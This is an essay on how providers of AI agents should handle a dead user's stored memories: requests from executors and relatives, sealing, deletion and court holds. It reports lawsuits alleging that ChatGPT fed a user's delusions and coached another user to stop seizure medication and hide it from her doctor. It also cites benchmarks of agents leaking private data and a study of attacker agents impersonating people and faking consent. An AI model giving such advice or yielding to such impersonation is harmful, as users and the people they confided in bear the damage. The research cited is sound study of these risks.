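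If the executor and the friend disagree about what the agent should do, the executor decides on matters involving the estate's property. For example, the executor can have the agent list the unpaid bills even if the friend wants it switched off. The executor can't use that authority to open notes that Ana validly closed, and neither of them may have the agent write as Ana.

A user may also have two executors. John Ajemian's brother and sister served together, for example. California generally requires two executors to agree. If one asks the agent to pay the rent and the other asks it to end the lease, the agent should do neither and tell both when the rent is due.

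In California, the probate court has exclusive jurisdiction over proceedings under the act, and the provider can insist on a court order before it discloses anything. But a hearing could easily cost more than Ana's disputed records are worth, so the provider should first offer the friend and the executor separate copies of whatever each may see, and keep the agent paused while they decide.

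## Answering requests from family and heirs

Most relatives who contact a dead user's agent want a particular piece of information, such as whether she hoped to be cremated. They often need it before a court appoints an executor. The agent can usually help without giving them access to the rest of its memory, if it asks the same five questions about every request.

1. **Who is asking?** The agent needs a name and a relationship to the user. After a reported death, it should treat anyone signed in as the user as an unknown person.
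2. **What proves it?** The proof should match the harm the answer could do. A phone number the user saved years ago is enough for the kennel's address. Someone who wants bank records should send the court's letters, which the provider's staff should check.
3. **Do they want access or control?** "What did she owe?" asks for access. "Pay it" asks for control, which requires authority over the estate.
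4. **What did the user say about it?** A written instruction counts most, followed by a remark in a transcript. A wish that the agent merely inferred should never open anything, though it can be a reason to keep something closed.
5. **What is the least that would meet the need?** A single fact reveals less than the note it came from, and the note reveals less than the chat.

Sealed memory is supposed to stay unread, so even a search for one fact is an exception. The provider should allow it only if the fact is needed before an executor can take over. It should run one narrow search, have an employee check the result, and record the search and its result for the executor. Until the provider has confirmed the death, it should release only information that would do little harm if the user turned out to be alive.

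### What the agent can tell anyone at once

The agent can tell anyone who writes to it that it is an AI and has stopped acting for the user. It can also explain how to report a death and where to send documents, and take a message for the executor. It doesn't need proof of identity to do any of this, because it reveals nothing from its memory.

After Ana dies, her agent should not tell a stranger which bank she used, whether she left a will or who else has been in touch. It also should not announce her death to someone who may not have heard. If her brother writes to ask why she isn't answering, the agent should ask her daughter to phone him.

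The first reply to Ana's daughter could be: "I'm sorry to hear this. I'm Ana's AI agent. I've stopped buying things and sending messages for her. Her dog's stay at the kennel ends tomorrow. Can you collect it, or would you like the kennel to keep it longer?" One short condolence is enough. The agent shouldn't claim to be grieving or imitate Ana's way of writing.

The agent also shouldn't comfort relatives with what it remembers about the user. "She talked about you all the time" may be kind, but it discloses something about private conversations, and the next relative will notice if the agent doesn't say the same to them.

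Bereaved people often ask the same question twice or send the wrong document. The agent should answer again without mentioning the repetition, and should offer a human contact early. If a relative seems to be in danger, getting them help takes priority over these rules.

### Six requests about Ana

The table applies the procedure to six requests, assuming that Ana left the one-page instruction sheet.

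| Request | Proof | Access or control | Ana's instructions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter wants to know her funeral wishes | A number Ana had saved, and a call from the provider's staff | Access | Her daughter may have what she needs for the funeral | The wish, in Ana's words, with its date |
| Her brother wants to know what she said about him | No proof would change the answer | Access | Nobody may read the private notes | The standard refusal |
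| The executor wants a list of debts | The court's letters | Access | The executor may read the household notes | Each creditor, amount, due date and supporting record |
| A stranger claims that Ana owed them money | The executor can assess it later | Access, or control if they want payment | None for creditors | How to make a claim |
| Her daughter writes from Ana's unlocked phone | Her own identity, not Ana's | Either | The same as for any request from her daughter | Whatever she could have under her own name |
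| Her daughter and brother give opposite orders | Proof of being an heir is not enough | Control | The executor takes over | The agent follows neither |

#### The funeral

Ana's daughter needs an answer within days. California generally lets an adult child arrange the funeral if there is no surviving spouse and nobody had authority over the dead person's health care, so her claim doesn't depend on the executor.

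Suppose Ana mentioned cremation during a chat about medical test results. The agent can quote the sentence about cremation, with its date, and leave out the test results. If she later told the agent she wanted a burial, it should give both statements. If she never mentioned the subject, the agent should tell her daughter that rather than guess.

#### The brother

What Ana said about her brother probably belongs to the 80 notes on her health and private life, which she closed to everyone. Even without that instruction, the agent would have reason to refuse to share it. People complain about relatives to work through their anger, and the agent may have recorded something she said on one bad evening as her settled opinion.

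If a user named Ana dies and her brother asks what she said about him, the agent should give him the same answer it would give anyone, whether or not its memories mention him: "I can't share what Ana said about other people." If the agent's policy were to share only kind remarks, he could infer from a refusal that it had none to share. The agent also shouldn't mention any email Ana left unsent, since the executor will decide what happens to it.

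This may deprive him of real comfort. Ana could have prevented that by leaving him a letter.

#### The executor and the creditor

From 29 June, the agent can give the executor a list of Ana's debts. It should separate debts supported by a bill or contract from those Ana only mentioned, such as money she owed a friend for dinner. It should also warn the executor that the list may be incomplete.

A hospital bill shows a debt and also hints at an illness. To deal with the debt, the executor needs to know the creditor and the amount, but not the diagnosis in the agent's notes.

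The agent should not tell the stranger who claims that Ana borrowed $4,000 whether it has any record of a loan. Criminals read obituaries and send false bills, and even an honest creditor could use the agent's answer as evidence against the estate. In California, creditors generally have at least four months to file a claim after the court issues the executor's letters. If the letters date from 29 June, creditors have until at least 29 October. The agent can explain the deadline, keep the message and refer the stranger to the probate court for the executor's name.

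#### The unlocked phone

A message from Ana's phone after 7 May is probably from her daughter or someone else in the flat. The agent shouldn't accuse the sender of fraud, because many relatives will have used the nearest device. It can explain that it has a report of Ana's death, offer an identity check in case she is alive, and invite a relative to write under their own name.

Refusing to answer family or heirs does little good if they can still read the whole chat history. The provider should hide the history and the memory summary as soon as it receives a credible report of the death, while keeping complete copies on its servers. This has a serious drawback, because some families have learned how a relative died only by opening the chats on a phone.

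#### The opposite orders

Suppose Ana's will leaves something to both her daughter and her brother. The daughter tells the agent to give the brother no information, and the brother tells it to send him a copy of everything the daughter receives. Neither has authority to give these orders. The agent should judge each request separately and keep each person's questions private from the other, though the executor may see both.

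If the brother asks when the funeral is, the agent should not pass on what the daughter told it. If he agrees, the agent can tell her he asked and leave the matter to the two of them or the funeral home.

### How long a secret should last

US law protects some kinds of secrets after a person's death, even against a strong demand for information. In July 1993, Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, consulted a private lawyer about investigations into the firing of White House travel staff. The private lawyer took three pages of notes. Foster killed himself nine days later, and a federal prosecutor eventually demanded the notes for a grand jury.

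In Swidler & Berlin v. United States (1998), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. The majority reasoned that people would tell their lawyers less if they expected disclosure after death, because they may still care about their reputation or about harm to friends and family. It acknowledged little empirical evidence either way. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, would have allowed exceptions, such as when the information could clear an innocent defendant.

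Attorney-client privilege has an exception for disputes between people who claim through the same dead client. If two heirs disagree about what a will means, the lawyer may have to testify, since this helps carry out what the client wanted. An agent can similarly consider whether sharing a memory serves what its user wanted. Telling Ana's daughter that Ana wanted to be cremated serves Ana's purpose in mentioning it, but repeating Ana's complaints to her brother does not.

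US law appears to give no general privilege to what people tell an AI agent. The majority's argument about candour is also weaker for agents, because people already confide in chatbots without any promise of secrecy after death. The better reasons for keeping Ana's notes closed are that she asked for it and that 40 of them contain things other people told her in confidence. Those people could be harmed if the notes get out, even if the dead have no interests.

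The federal privacy rule known as HIPAA protects health records for 50 years after the patient's death, which for Ana would be until May 2076. During that time, her executor can exercise her rights over the records. A hospital may also give relatives who were involved in her care information relevant to that involvement, unless it knows that she objected. HIPAA covers most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but generally not companies that provide personal agents. Those companies could still follow its approach of considering both the relative's role and the patient's wishes.

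A living relative may need information that would otherwise stay closed for fifty years. Suppose one of Ana's closed notes records a genetic test showing a high risk of cancer, which her daughter may have inherited. HIPAA lets a hospital give a dead patient's information to a doctor who is treating a relative, without the executor's permission. The agent's provider could ask the executor or a court to approve a similar disclosure, sending only that result to her daughter's doctor. This would override part of Ana's instruction, but it could prevent a death, and the other 119 closed notes would stay closed.

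### The dispute over Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats

A family most needs to know what the chats contain when they may help explain the death. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the home they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted videos of some of the conversations.

On 11 December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California court. The bank's central claim, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, is that OpenAI designed an AI that deluded a mentally unwell man into violence. The bank also accused OpenAI of withholding the complete chats.

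News reports differ on whose estate OpenAI refused. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleged that the company had declined to give Adams's estate the full history. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) mentions only "the estate". But in the passage of the complaint that Ars Technica quoted that month, Soelberg's estate had asked for the chats, on the grounds that they became its property when he died.

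Soelberg was the user, so the administrator of his estate is in much the same position as John Ajemian's brother and sister, who wanted his Yahoo emails. The administrator could try to get the chats with proof of Soelberg's consent or a court order. The videos show that Soelberg was willing to publish some conversations, but they are weak evidence that he consented to release the rest. Adams's executor, a bank, has no claim to the chats as the user's representative. Its best route is to have the court order OpenAI, as a defendant, to produce them as evidence.

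The two estates could also disagree over the chats. If Adams's estate had sued Soelberg's over her killing, his administrator would have had a reason to keep them private. Some relatives have ties to both sides of such a case. Soelberg's son Erik, for example, lost both his father and his grandmother. In a press release quoted by Axios, he said that ChatGPT had "pushed forward my father's darkest delusions".

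Soelberg's estate sued separately on 29 December in federal court in San Francisco. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement by the estate's lawyers, alleges that the chatbot worsened his mental health crisis and failed to guide him toward professional help. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the bank's state case to go ahead separately. Courthouse News reported that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. The state case focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, while the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

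As of late 2026, neither court appears to have published a decision on who is entitled to the chats. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for refusing, since federal law restricts what a company can release and Soelberg may have written about people who are still alive. But OpenAI is a defendant, and the chats could help prove the case against it. A company with that conflict of interest should preserve everything and let a court or an independent reviewer decide what is relevant.

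### Families who already had the chats

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. Her parents could open her ChatGPT without asking OpenAI because they had her phone. 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that they looked at it while settling her affairs and then decided to sue.

The parents of a Seattle woman who died sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Their suit alleges that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide this from a doctor, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026). It joins a group of product liability claims against OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and pointed out that the version of ChatGPT she used is no longer available. No court has yet decided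 whether ChatGPT caused her death.

The reporters had the complete transcripts, more than 270,000 messages over three years. They found that Wan had expressed concern about reducing the medication at least 158 times. A family with only her last few messages could not have shown how often she had hesitated or how the chatbot had responded over time.

Her case is a hard test of the rule of least disclosure. She began asking about reducing this drug in January 2026 and sent her last message on 11 February. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. At that rate, those six weeks would contain about 18,000 messages, counting one reply to each of hers, or 7% of the total. Releasing only those would have protected most of what she wrote about her relationships and other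 private matters.

A search for only the seizure drug would also have missed important evidence. The Chinese summary describes an earlier exchange in which ChatGPT approved of her changing her antidepressant dose without telling her doctor. A reviewer may therefore need to read far more than the family receives.

Nobody knows whether Wan would have wanted her parents or reporters to read three years of her conversations. Her parents had a strong reason to read them, but they were able to only because they could open her phone.

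The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, also had their son's chats. They brought the first wrongful death case against OpenAI that August, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). Their *First Amended Complaint* describes individual exchanges in detail, including ones about his closeness to his family.

Two families could read what a chatbot had told their child, while Soelberg's estate reportedly had to ask the company, which refused. If providers start hiding chats after a death, as I think they should, they also need to give families another way to get the evidence that the phone provided. When a relative suspects that the agent contributed to the death and asks for the record to be kept, the provider should preserve all of it that day, without requiring the relative to show what it contains. An independent reviewer could then examine it while the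 family applies to a court.

### Parents of dead children in the UK

Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has been able to require technology companies to preserve data about a dead child's online activity at the request of the coroner investigating the death, according to its *Preserving information about a child's online activity following a coroner's request* (2025). Outer Temple Chambers' *Enhanced Information Gathering Powers for Coroners in Child Death Investigations* attributes this power to section 124 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

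That depends on officials acting before the data disappears. In a House of Lords debate on 27 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker said the law was not working. Police had downloaded data belonging to Jools, the son of campaigner Ellen Roome, in 2022 but were only beginning to examine it at the time of the debate. An amendment moved in March, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, proposed that police treat possible online harm as a primary line of enquiry when a child dies.

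Roome had campaigned for automatic preservation, and in February the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told her that the government would introduce it. Under "Jools' Law", companies would have to preserve the data within five days of a child's death, according to SoGlos' *'No platform gets a free pass'*. The government said it would make the change through the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April. Preserving the data does not give parents access to it, so they may still depend on a coroner or a court for that.

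It is doubtful how far this applies to chatbots. The preservation power is part of the Online Safety Act, which mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service, but a child's private conversation with an AI fits neither category well. The new act is set to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Those rules aim to prevent harm to users and would not necessarily require a company to preserve a dead child's chats. The government was still considering further measures when the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

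The protections for children would not have helped the parents of a 31-year-old like Wan, even in Britain. A provider can still apply the five-day limit to users of all ages. Storing a copy of a dead user's chats costs little, and nobody has to read them unless a question arises.

### How well AI agents keep secrets

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a language model can't be left to run this procedure alone, because it can't reliably tell what to share and with whom. However, newer models have replaced many of those tested.

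An agent may refuse to disclose a fact but then share a document that contains it. In 2026 tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, then forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the same person asked for it. In the same way, Ana's daughter could ask for "the chat where Mum mentioned her funeral" and receive a chat that also contains a diagnosis.

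Small risks of disclosure add up when an agent answers many requests, and a grieving relative may well ask the same question several times. *CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave models more than 100 personal details about each of several invented users, then set tasks that called for some of the details but not others. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different runs.

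Suppose each of Ana's 120 closed notes had only a 1% chance of slipping into the agent's answers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would get out is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

Telling an agent to keep information private is not enough to prevent leaks. *MAGPIE*, a 2025 benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, tested agents that had to work with others while protecting private information. Even when explicitly told not to reveal it, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

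Some people may also falsely claim authority to make a request. In a 2025 study, *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang had one AI agent try to extract information from another, and used a search program to improve both sides. The attackers moved from asking directly to impersonating other people and faking consent. The most effective defences made the agent follow fixed steps to verify identity before sharing anything. One of those steps can be asking the user, but after the user dies, the provider has to check consent against a written record or the court's letters.

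The provider should therefore not give the model access to closed notes when answering a relative. For the funeral question, a separate program would search the memory, and an employee would approve one sentence. The model talking to Ana's daughter would receive only that sentence, so it could not reveal anything else from the memory, however often she asked.

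## Keeping, sealing, passing on or deleting memories

After the urgent requests are handled, somebody has to decide what happens to everything the agent stored about Ana. The provider can keep the memory as it is, seal it so that nobody reads or uses it for a set time, pass it on to the executor or family, or delete it. Keeping the memory requires no decision, and sealing it leaves the other choices open. Passing it on may comfort relatives or help settle the estate, while deleting it is the surest way to protect a secret.

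### Whether disclosure can wrong a dead person

If the provider gave Ana's daughter the 80 notes on Ana's health and private life, Ana would never know. If the disclosure cannot harm Ana, her wish for privacy may count for less against what living people want.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1970s that a person's interests can outlast their life. On this view, harming someone means setting back something they have a stake in, whether or not they find out. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) illustrates the argument with Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Many people would say his life is going worse than he thinks. If he can be harmed without feeling it, it is hard to see why the same betrayal should become harmless when he dies.

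Ernest Partridge and Joan Callahan replied in the 1980s that a dead person cannot be a victim of anything. The man in Nagel's example exists while his friends mock him. On this view, a disclosure after 4 May cannot harm Ana, because she no longer exists.

George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the harm falls on the person who was once alive, whom Hauskeller (2017) calls the "ante-mortem person". While Ana was alive, she wanted her notes to stay private. A disclosure after her death makes it true that this wish was going to fail, so her life went slightly worse than it seemed to. The disclosure does this without changing the past. Heathwood compares the situation to that of a smoker who announces her last cigarette and then smokes another five years later, which makes the announcement false but doesn't cause anything to happen in the past.

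A harder objection concerns wishes that people no longer have. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he has lost interest by then, missing the ride doesn't harm him. According to the objection, ignoring a dead person's wishes is equally harmless, because the dead no longer want anything. People who believe the dead can be harmed can reply that the boy changed his mind, whereas Ana never did. Heathwood finds this reply incomplete, because the ride would seem just as pointless if the boy had lost the wish after a blow to the head.

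Partridge still thought it wrong to betray the trust of the dead, because doing so harms the living. People make wills and confide secrets because they expect others to follow the wills and keep the secrets after they die, and every breach weakens that expectation. *Data After Death*, an article on the records of burn patients, describes a similar argument for privacy after death, based partly on public trust in research.

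The argument from trust is the most useful for a provider because it holds whether or not the dead can be harmed. A company with millions of users cannot routinely open dead people's memories without living users hearing about it. But a single disclosure that nobody heard about would not damage trust. Most users could probably also accept a published rule that lets a court open a memory for a serious reason. Anyone who agrees with Pitcher should want stronger protection than the argument from trust provides, because on his view even a secret disclosure would wrong Ana.

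In *Privacy law and the dead*, Nwabueze and White (2026) argue that England and Wales protect privacy after death too weakly. They draw on the philosopher David Boonin's argument that people can be harmed by things that happen after they die.

### Three principles for AI companies

van Kempen and colleagues, who tested how ChatGPT and Replika responded to a user's death, also propose three principles for dead users' data:

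1. **Right to be forgotten.** Users can order deletion after death or after a period of inactivity. The company verifies the death, deletes the data and removes its influence from AI models.
2. **Data inheritance and ownership.** Users can pass their rights over the data to heirs. The heirs may have the company delete it, receive the data itself, or receive its monetary value without seeing it.
3. **Purpose limits and harm prevention.** If users donate data for research or another public purpose, a binding agreement limits how organisations may use it and protects the user's dignity and surviving relatives.

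They suggest that consent to continued use could last for a fixed time, such as five or ten years. The organisation would then have to get a new agreement or delete the data.

Existing platforms fall well short of this. The researchers found that companies mostly handle a death at the account level. The chatbot companies' deletion rules assume that a living user makes the request, and they allow exceptions. Character.AI, which lets people build chatbots of real or fictional characters, may keep some deleted data for legal or safety reasons without a clear time limit. Finch, a self-care app, accepts deletion requests but can keep using aggregated data that does not identify anyone.

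The principles are a reasonable minimum for users who made a choice, but they give little help when a user left no instructions. They also don't cover how to protect evidence that a user has ordered deleted. The idea of paying heirs is the weakest part, because Ana's daughter could receive money for data that included the 40 notes of other people's confidences, while those people bore the risk.

### What people want done with their data

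Surveys show no consensus on what should happen to people's data after they die. Grimm and Chiasson (2014), in *Survey on the Fate of Digital Footprints after Death*, questioned 400 people, 100 each from the US, Britain, India and a group of South-East Asian countries. Most wanted companies to delete their data or give it to their next of kin, and they again favoured deletion when asked about particular types of account. The participants were online workers who were paid 50 cents each, and none was over 70.

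In a YouGov poll about social media, 25% of Britons wanted complete deletion, 26% wanted their information to go to family and friends, and 7% wanted their profiles to stay online forever. Among people aged 65 and over, 34% wanted deletion, compared with 17% of those aged 18 to 25.

Israelis leaned more towards access. In a survey summarised by *From Personal Data to Digital Legacy* (2021), 45% to 50% wanted somebody to have full access to their accounts, 31% to 36% wanted nobody to have any, and about a fifth preferred partial access. But in *The digital legacy in end-of-life care*, a survey of professionals and volunteers who care for the dying, 59.7% of respondents wanted their own online life deleted.

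People's wishes differ by type of data, though often only modestly. The Israeli answers varied by about five percentage points between email, social networks and cloud storage. *A survey of individuals' willingness to share real-world data postmortem with researchers*, which had 399 responses, found a wider range for health data. Of respondents, 67% would donate their medical records after death, 63% their prescription history, 54% their genetic data and 53% their fitness tracker data.

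Who would receive the data also matters. In two studies, Holt, Smeddinck and colleagues (*Post-mortem information management*, 2024) found that people's views of appropriate access depended on the recipient and the type of data, and differed between life and death. In eight focus groups with Israeli internet users, Morse and Birnhack (*The continuity principle of digital remains*) found broad support for continuing a person's privacy choices after death. By that standard, the agent should not share Ana's private data with anyone she kept out of her private life.

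These studies mostly concern accounts and records that people know they have. Users may feel differently about notes that an AI wrote about them, especially if they never read the notes.

Most people also leave no usable instructions. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 14,631 of its members in April 2024 and found that 76% had no plan for their digital assets and only 3% had covered them in a will. *Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK* (Harbinja, Morse and Edwards, 2025) surveyed 1,766 adults and found that they wanted control over their data but rarely knew about or used the tools that provide it. *The posthumous privacy paradox* identifies a group of Israeli users who want privacy after death but do nothing to secure it. *The Politics of Postmortem Privacy* (Figueroa, 2026) points out that other people would like their relatives to have access but lock them out by doing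 nothing.

### The default when the user left no instructions

People are so divided that no default will match what nearly all users wanted. It is better to compare defaults by how much damage each does when it goes against a user's wishes.

| Default | If the user wanted deletion | If the user wanted the family to have everything |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as it is | Anyone who can log in may read it | The family can read it only if they can log in |
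| Seal for a set time | The data survives for some years, unread | The family has to wait or apply for it |
| Pass on | Relatives learn things they cannot forget | The family gets it, along with other people's secrets |
| Delete | The user gets what they wanted | The family loses it permanently |

There is a reasonable case for deletion, because people tell an AI things they would never write in a diary, and relatives rarely miss notes they did not know existed. But deletion can destroy keepsakes, such as a recipe or a story Ana dictated for her daughter, and it can destroy evidence. Without the surviving chats, Bowen Wan's parents could not have shown how often she had hesitated about reducing her medication. If providers deleted everything when a user died, they would regularly erase evidence against themselves.

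Handing everything over has a precedent, since whoever clears a dead person's flat usually finds the letters and diaries. But a diary contains what its writer chose to put there, while an agent's memory also contains the agent's guesses and other people's secrets. It is also easier to search, so a daughter who would need weeks to read a box of letters could search the agent's entire memory for her own name in a second.

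Sealing does the least damage if it turns out to be the wrong choice, so it should be the default. But some users who would have wanted immediate deletion won't get it, and some families will feel that yet another company is obstructing them. Providers can reduce both problems by asking every user to choose what happens to their memories when they set up the agent, and again every year or so.

#### How to seal a memory

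When someone credibly reports the death, the provider should save a fixed copy of the memory and stop any background process that rewrites it. It should then encrypt the copy, remove it from the agent's search index, and exclude it from advertising and model training. Opening the copy should require two people, such as a member of the provider's staff and the executor, and the provider should record each opening. The narrow searches for urgent facts, such as funeral wishes, are exceptions to the seal.

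The provider should also lock the user's setting for whether their chats can be used to train models. OpenAI, for example, lets consumers make this choice. A relative who is still logged in after the user dies shouldn't be able to change it.

#### How long the seal should last

The seal has to last long enough for ordinary disputes to arise. Ana's creditors have until at least 29 October 2026 to make claims. Tax disputes can arise later, because the federal tax authority generally has three years to question a return and California has four. If the executor files Ana's last return in April 2027, California can generally question it until April 2031. A five-year seal would end just after that, on 4 May 2031.

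European countries that protect dead people's data tend to limit how long the protection lasts. According to Figueroa, Estonia's protection lasts 10 years, while in Italy, Portugal and Spain it effectively ends when particular people, such as the heirs, have died.

A seal without an end date would expose the memory to hackers and careless staff indefinitely. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a breach exposes it. The chance of at least one breach is then:

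- over 5 years: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%
- over 50 years: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The 1% figure is invented, but any constant risk adds up this way, while the chance that somebody will still need the notes probably falls over time.

Five years is too short if the user leaves a young child, who cannot ask for anything independently until adulthood. In that case the seal should last until the child has had a few years as an adult to decide.

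#### Who pays for storage

The provider should pay to store text, because it costs almost nothing. At 1,000 characters each, Wan's 270,000 messages would take up about 270 megabytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for five years would cost about 32 cents. A hundred gigabytes of photos and video would cost $120 over the same period, so the provider could reasonably ask the estate to pay for large files or collect them. Staff time will cost more than storage, since somebody has to check the documents of everyone who asks for access.

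The provider must not treat an unpaid subscription as a reason to delete the memory. After 7 May, Ana's subscription may lapse because the provider itself has blocked her agent's payments.

Some providers won't last five years. Grimm and Chiasson found that eight of 18 online services related to death listed in a 2010 book had already disappeared. Before a company shuts off its servers, it should offer the executor the encrypted copy, with the key sent separately. If another company buys it, the buyer should have to honour the seal.

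#### What happens when the time runs out

Six months before the seal ends, the provider should write to the executor and any heirs it knows of. The letter should give the deletion date and explain how to apply for an extension, without describing what the memory contains. If nobody shows a good reason to keep the memory, the provider should delete it.

Releasing the memory to the family at that point would be a mistake, because many of the people who confided in Ana will still be alive in 2031, and the family's silence for five years does not mean those people have consented. Relatives who want a keepsake can ask for it during the five years, and a reviewer can extract a recipe or a family story without opening the rest.

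Automatic deletion can destroy historical evidence. Figueroa argues that in societies emerging from colonial or authoritarian rule, privacy for the dead can conflict with demands for truth and accountability. If a user disappeared after criticising a government, for example, the agent's memories may help show what happened. Courts, human rights investigators and public archives, as well as relatives, should therefore be able to apply for an extension.

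### Sorting Ana's 300 notes

If Ana left the one-page instruction sheet, the provider should follow it. The table compares that with the default.

| Notes | If Ana left the sheet | If she left no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 180 on her household and money | A copy for the executor | Sealed until the executor obtains a court order, then a copy of what the estate needs |
| 80 on her health and private life | Sealed, then deleted once the executor confirms that no claim or dispute requires them | Sealed until May 2031, then deleted |
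| 40 on what others confided | The same as for the 80 private notes | Sealed and never passed to the family, then deleted once no claim or dispute requires them |

Software can do the first sorting, but a person should check the result before anything leaves the provider. If the software misclassified 5% of the 120 closed notes as household notes, the executor would receive six private ones. An employee who spent a minute on each note marked for release could check them all in about three hours. That employee would read some things Ana meant to keep private, but this is better than sending them to someone who knew her.

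Some notes contain both information to pass on and information to seal. For example, a household note might record that Ana lent $500 to a neighbour who had lost a job and hadn't told their family. The executor needs the neighbour's name and the amount, because the loan belongs to the estate, but the rest of the note should stay sealed.

#### What other people told Ana

Ana could decide to reveal her own secrets, but not those of her friends. Even if she had left instructions to give her daughter everything, the provider should hold back the 40 notes.

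Toplean (2026), in *Digital death and posthumous data*, argues that decisions about a dead person's data affect relatives and communities, so consent should involve more than one individual. Shared consent makes sense for a genetic test that also reveals something about Ana's daughter, but it works badly for secrets that friends confided. To ask a friend for consent, an employee would have to read the secret, work out whose it was and tell the friend that a record existed. Deleting the record unread would spare the friend this.

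A friend might also write to the provider first, worried about what Ana's agent had stored. The provider can promise to exclude anything about the friend from any release, without confirming that it holds such information. If the friend has a legal right to see or erase the data, as people in Europe may, the provider will have to check their identity and then search for it.

#### What the agent inferred

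Some of the agent's 300 notes record what Ana said, and others record what the agent concluded. Suppose it noticed that she bought wine every week and had looked up an addiction clinic, and wrote that she might be hiding a drinking problem. The wine could have been for a book club and the clinic for a friend. Ana can no longer correct the note, and a relative could easily take it for something she had confessed.

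Each note should show whether the user stated the fact or the agent inferred it, and link to the passage it came from. The executor can use an inferred household note as a lead. For example, if the agent guessed that Ana had a second bank account, the executor can ask the bank. Inferences about her health, character or relationships should never go to the family.

The provider should seal these inferences with the rest, even though they may be false, and delete them no later than the passages they came from. If somebody later claims that the agent gave Ana harmful advice, a false inference could help explain why.

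### What deletion reaches

Deleting Ana's notes completely requires removing them from several places, not just from the screen.

The **live store** holds the notes, transcripts and files that the agent uses. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the user's account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

When the provider deletes memories, it should also delete the lists of numbers in the search index, because someone with the right software can sometimes use them to reconstruct much of the text.

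**Backups.** Providers keep copies in case a system fails, and usually overwrite them on a schedule. If an engineer restores an old backup, a deleted note can come back. The provider can prevent this by keeping a list of deletions and repeating them after any restoration. It can also encrypt each user's memory with a separate key from the beginning. Destroying every copy of the key then makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those in backups.

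**Trained models.** If the provider trained a model on Ana's chats, it can't remove them from the model by deleting a file, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly and mixes her influence with everyone else's. The sure way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data, which would be far too expensive to do for one person. Cheaper methods try to make a model "unlearn" specific data, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. Van Kempen and colleagues include this removal in their first principle but leave how to verify it to future work. For now, a provider can realistically promise only to keep a dead user's data out of future training.

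**Copies elsewhere.** Deleting the agent's memory does not delete emails the agent sent, files it saved in other accounts or an export on the executor's laptop. Whoever holds a copy has to delete it separately.

The provider should give the executor a dated statement of what it deleted, what it could not delete and when the last backup will expire. A message that says only "your data has been deleted" would leave out the most important exceptions.

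### When a court forbids deletion

A court can order a company to keep data that its users have deleted, as happened to OpenAI in 2025 in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order required it to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order also covered data from many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not from ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

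OpenAI stored this data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access it. The company objected that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. As a defendant, OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, but the order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In its most recent update, on 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was still holding some user data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It had not yet given the stored data to the newspaper or the court. But preserved data is sometimes read, and veda.ng reports that the parties have also fought over access to 20 million conversations.

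If Ana used ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, some of her conversations could still be in that store after her executor deletes everything else. Neither her instruction sheet nor her executor can override a legal duty to preserve them. The provider should tell the executor that the hold exists and roughly which dates it covers. When the hold ends, the provider should delete the data without waiting for another request.

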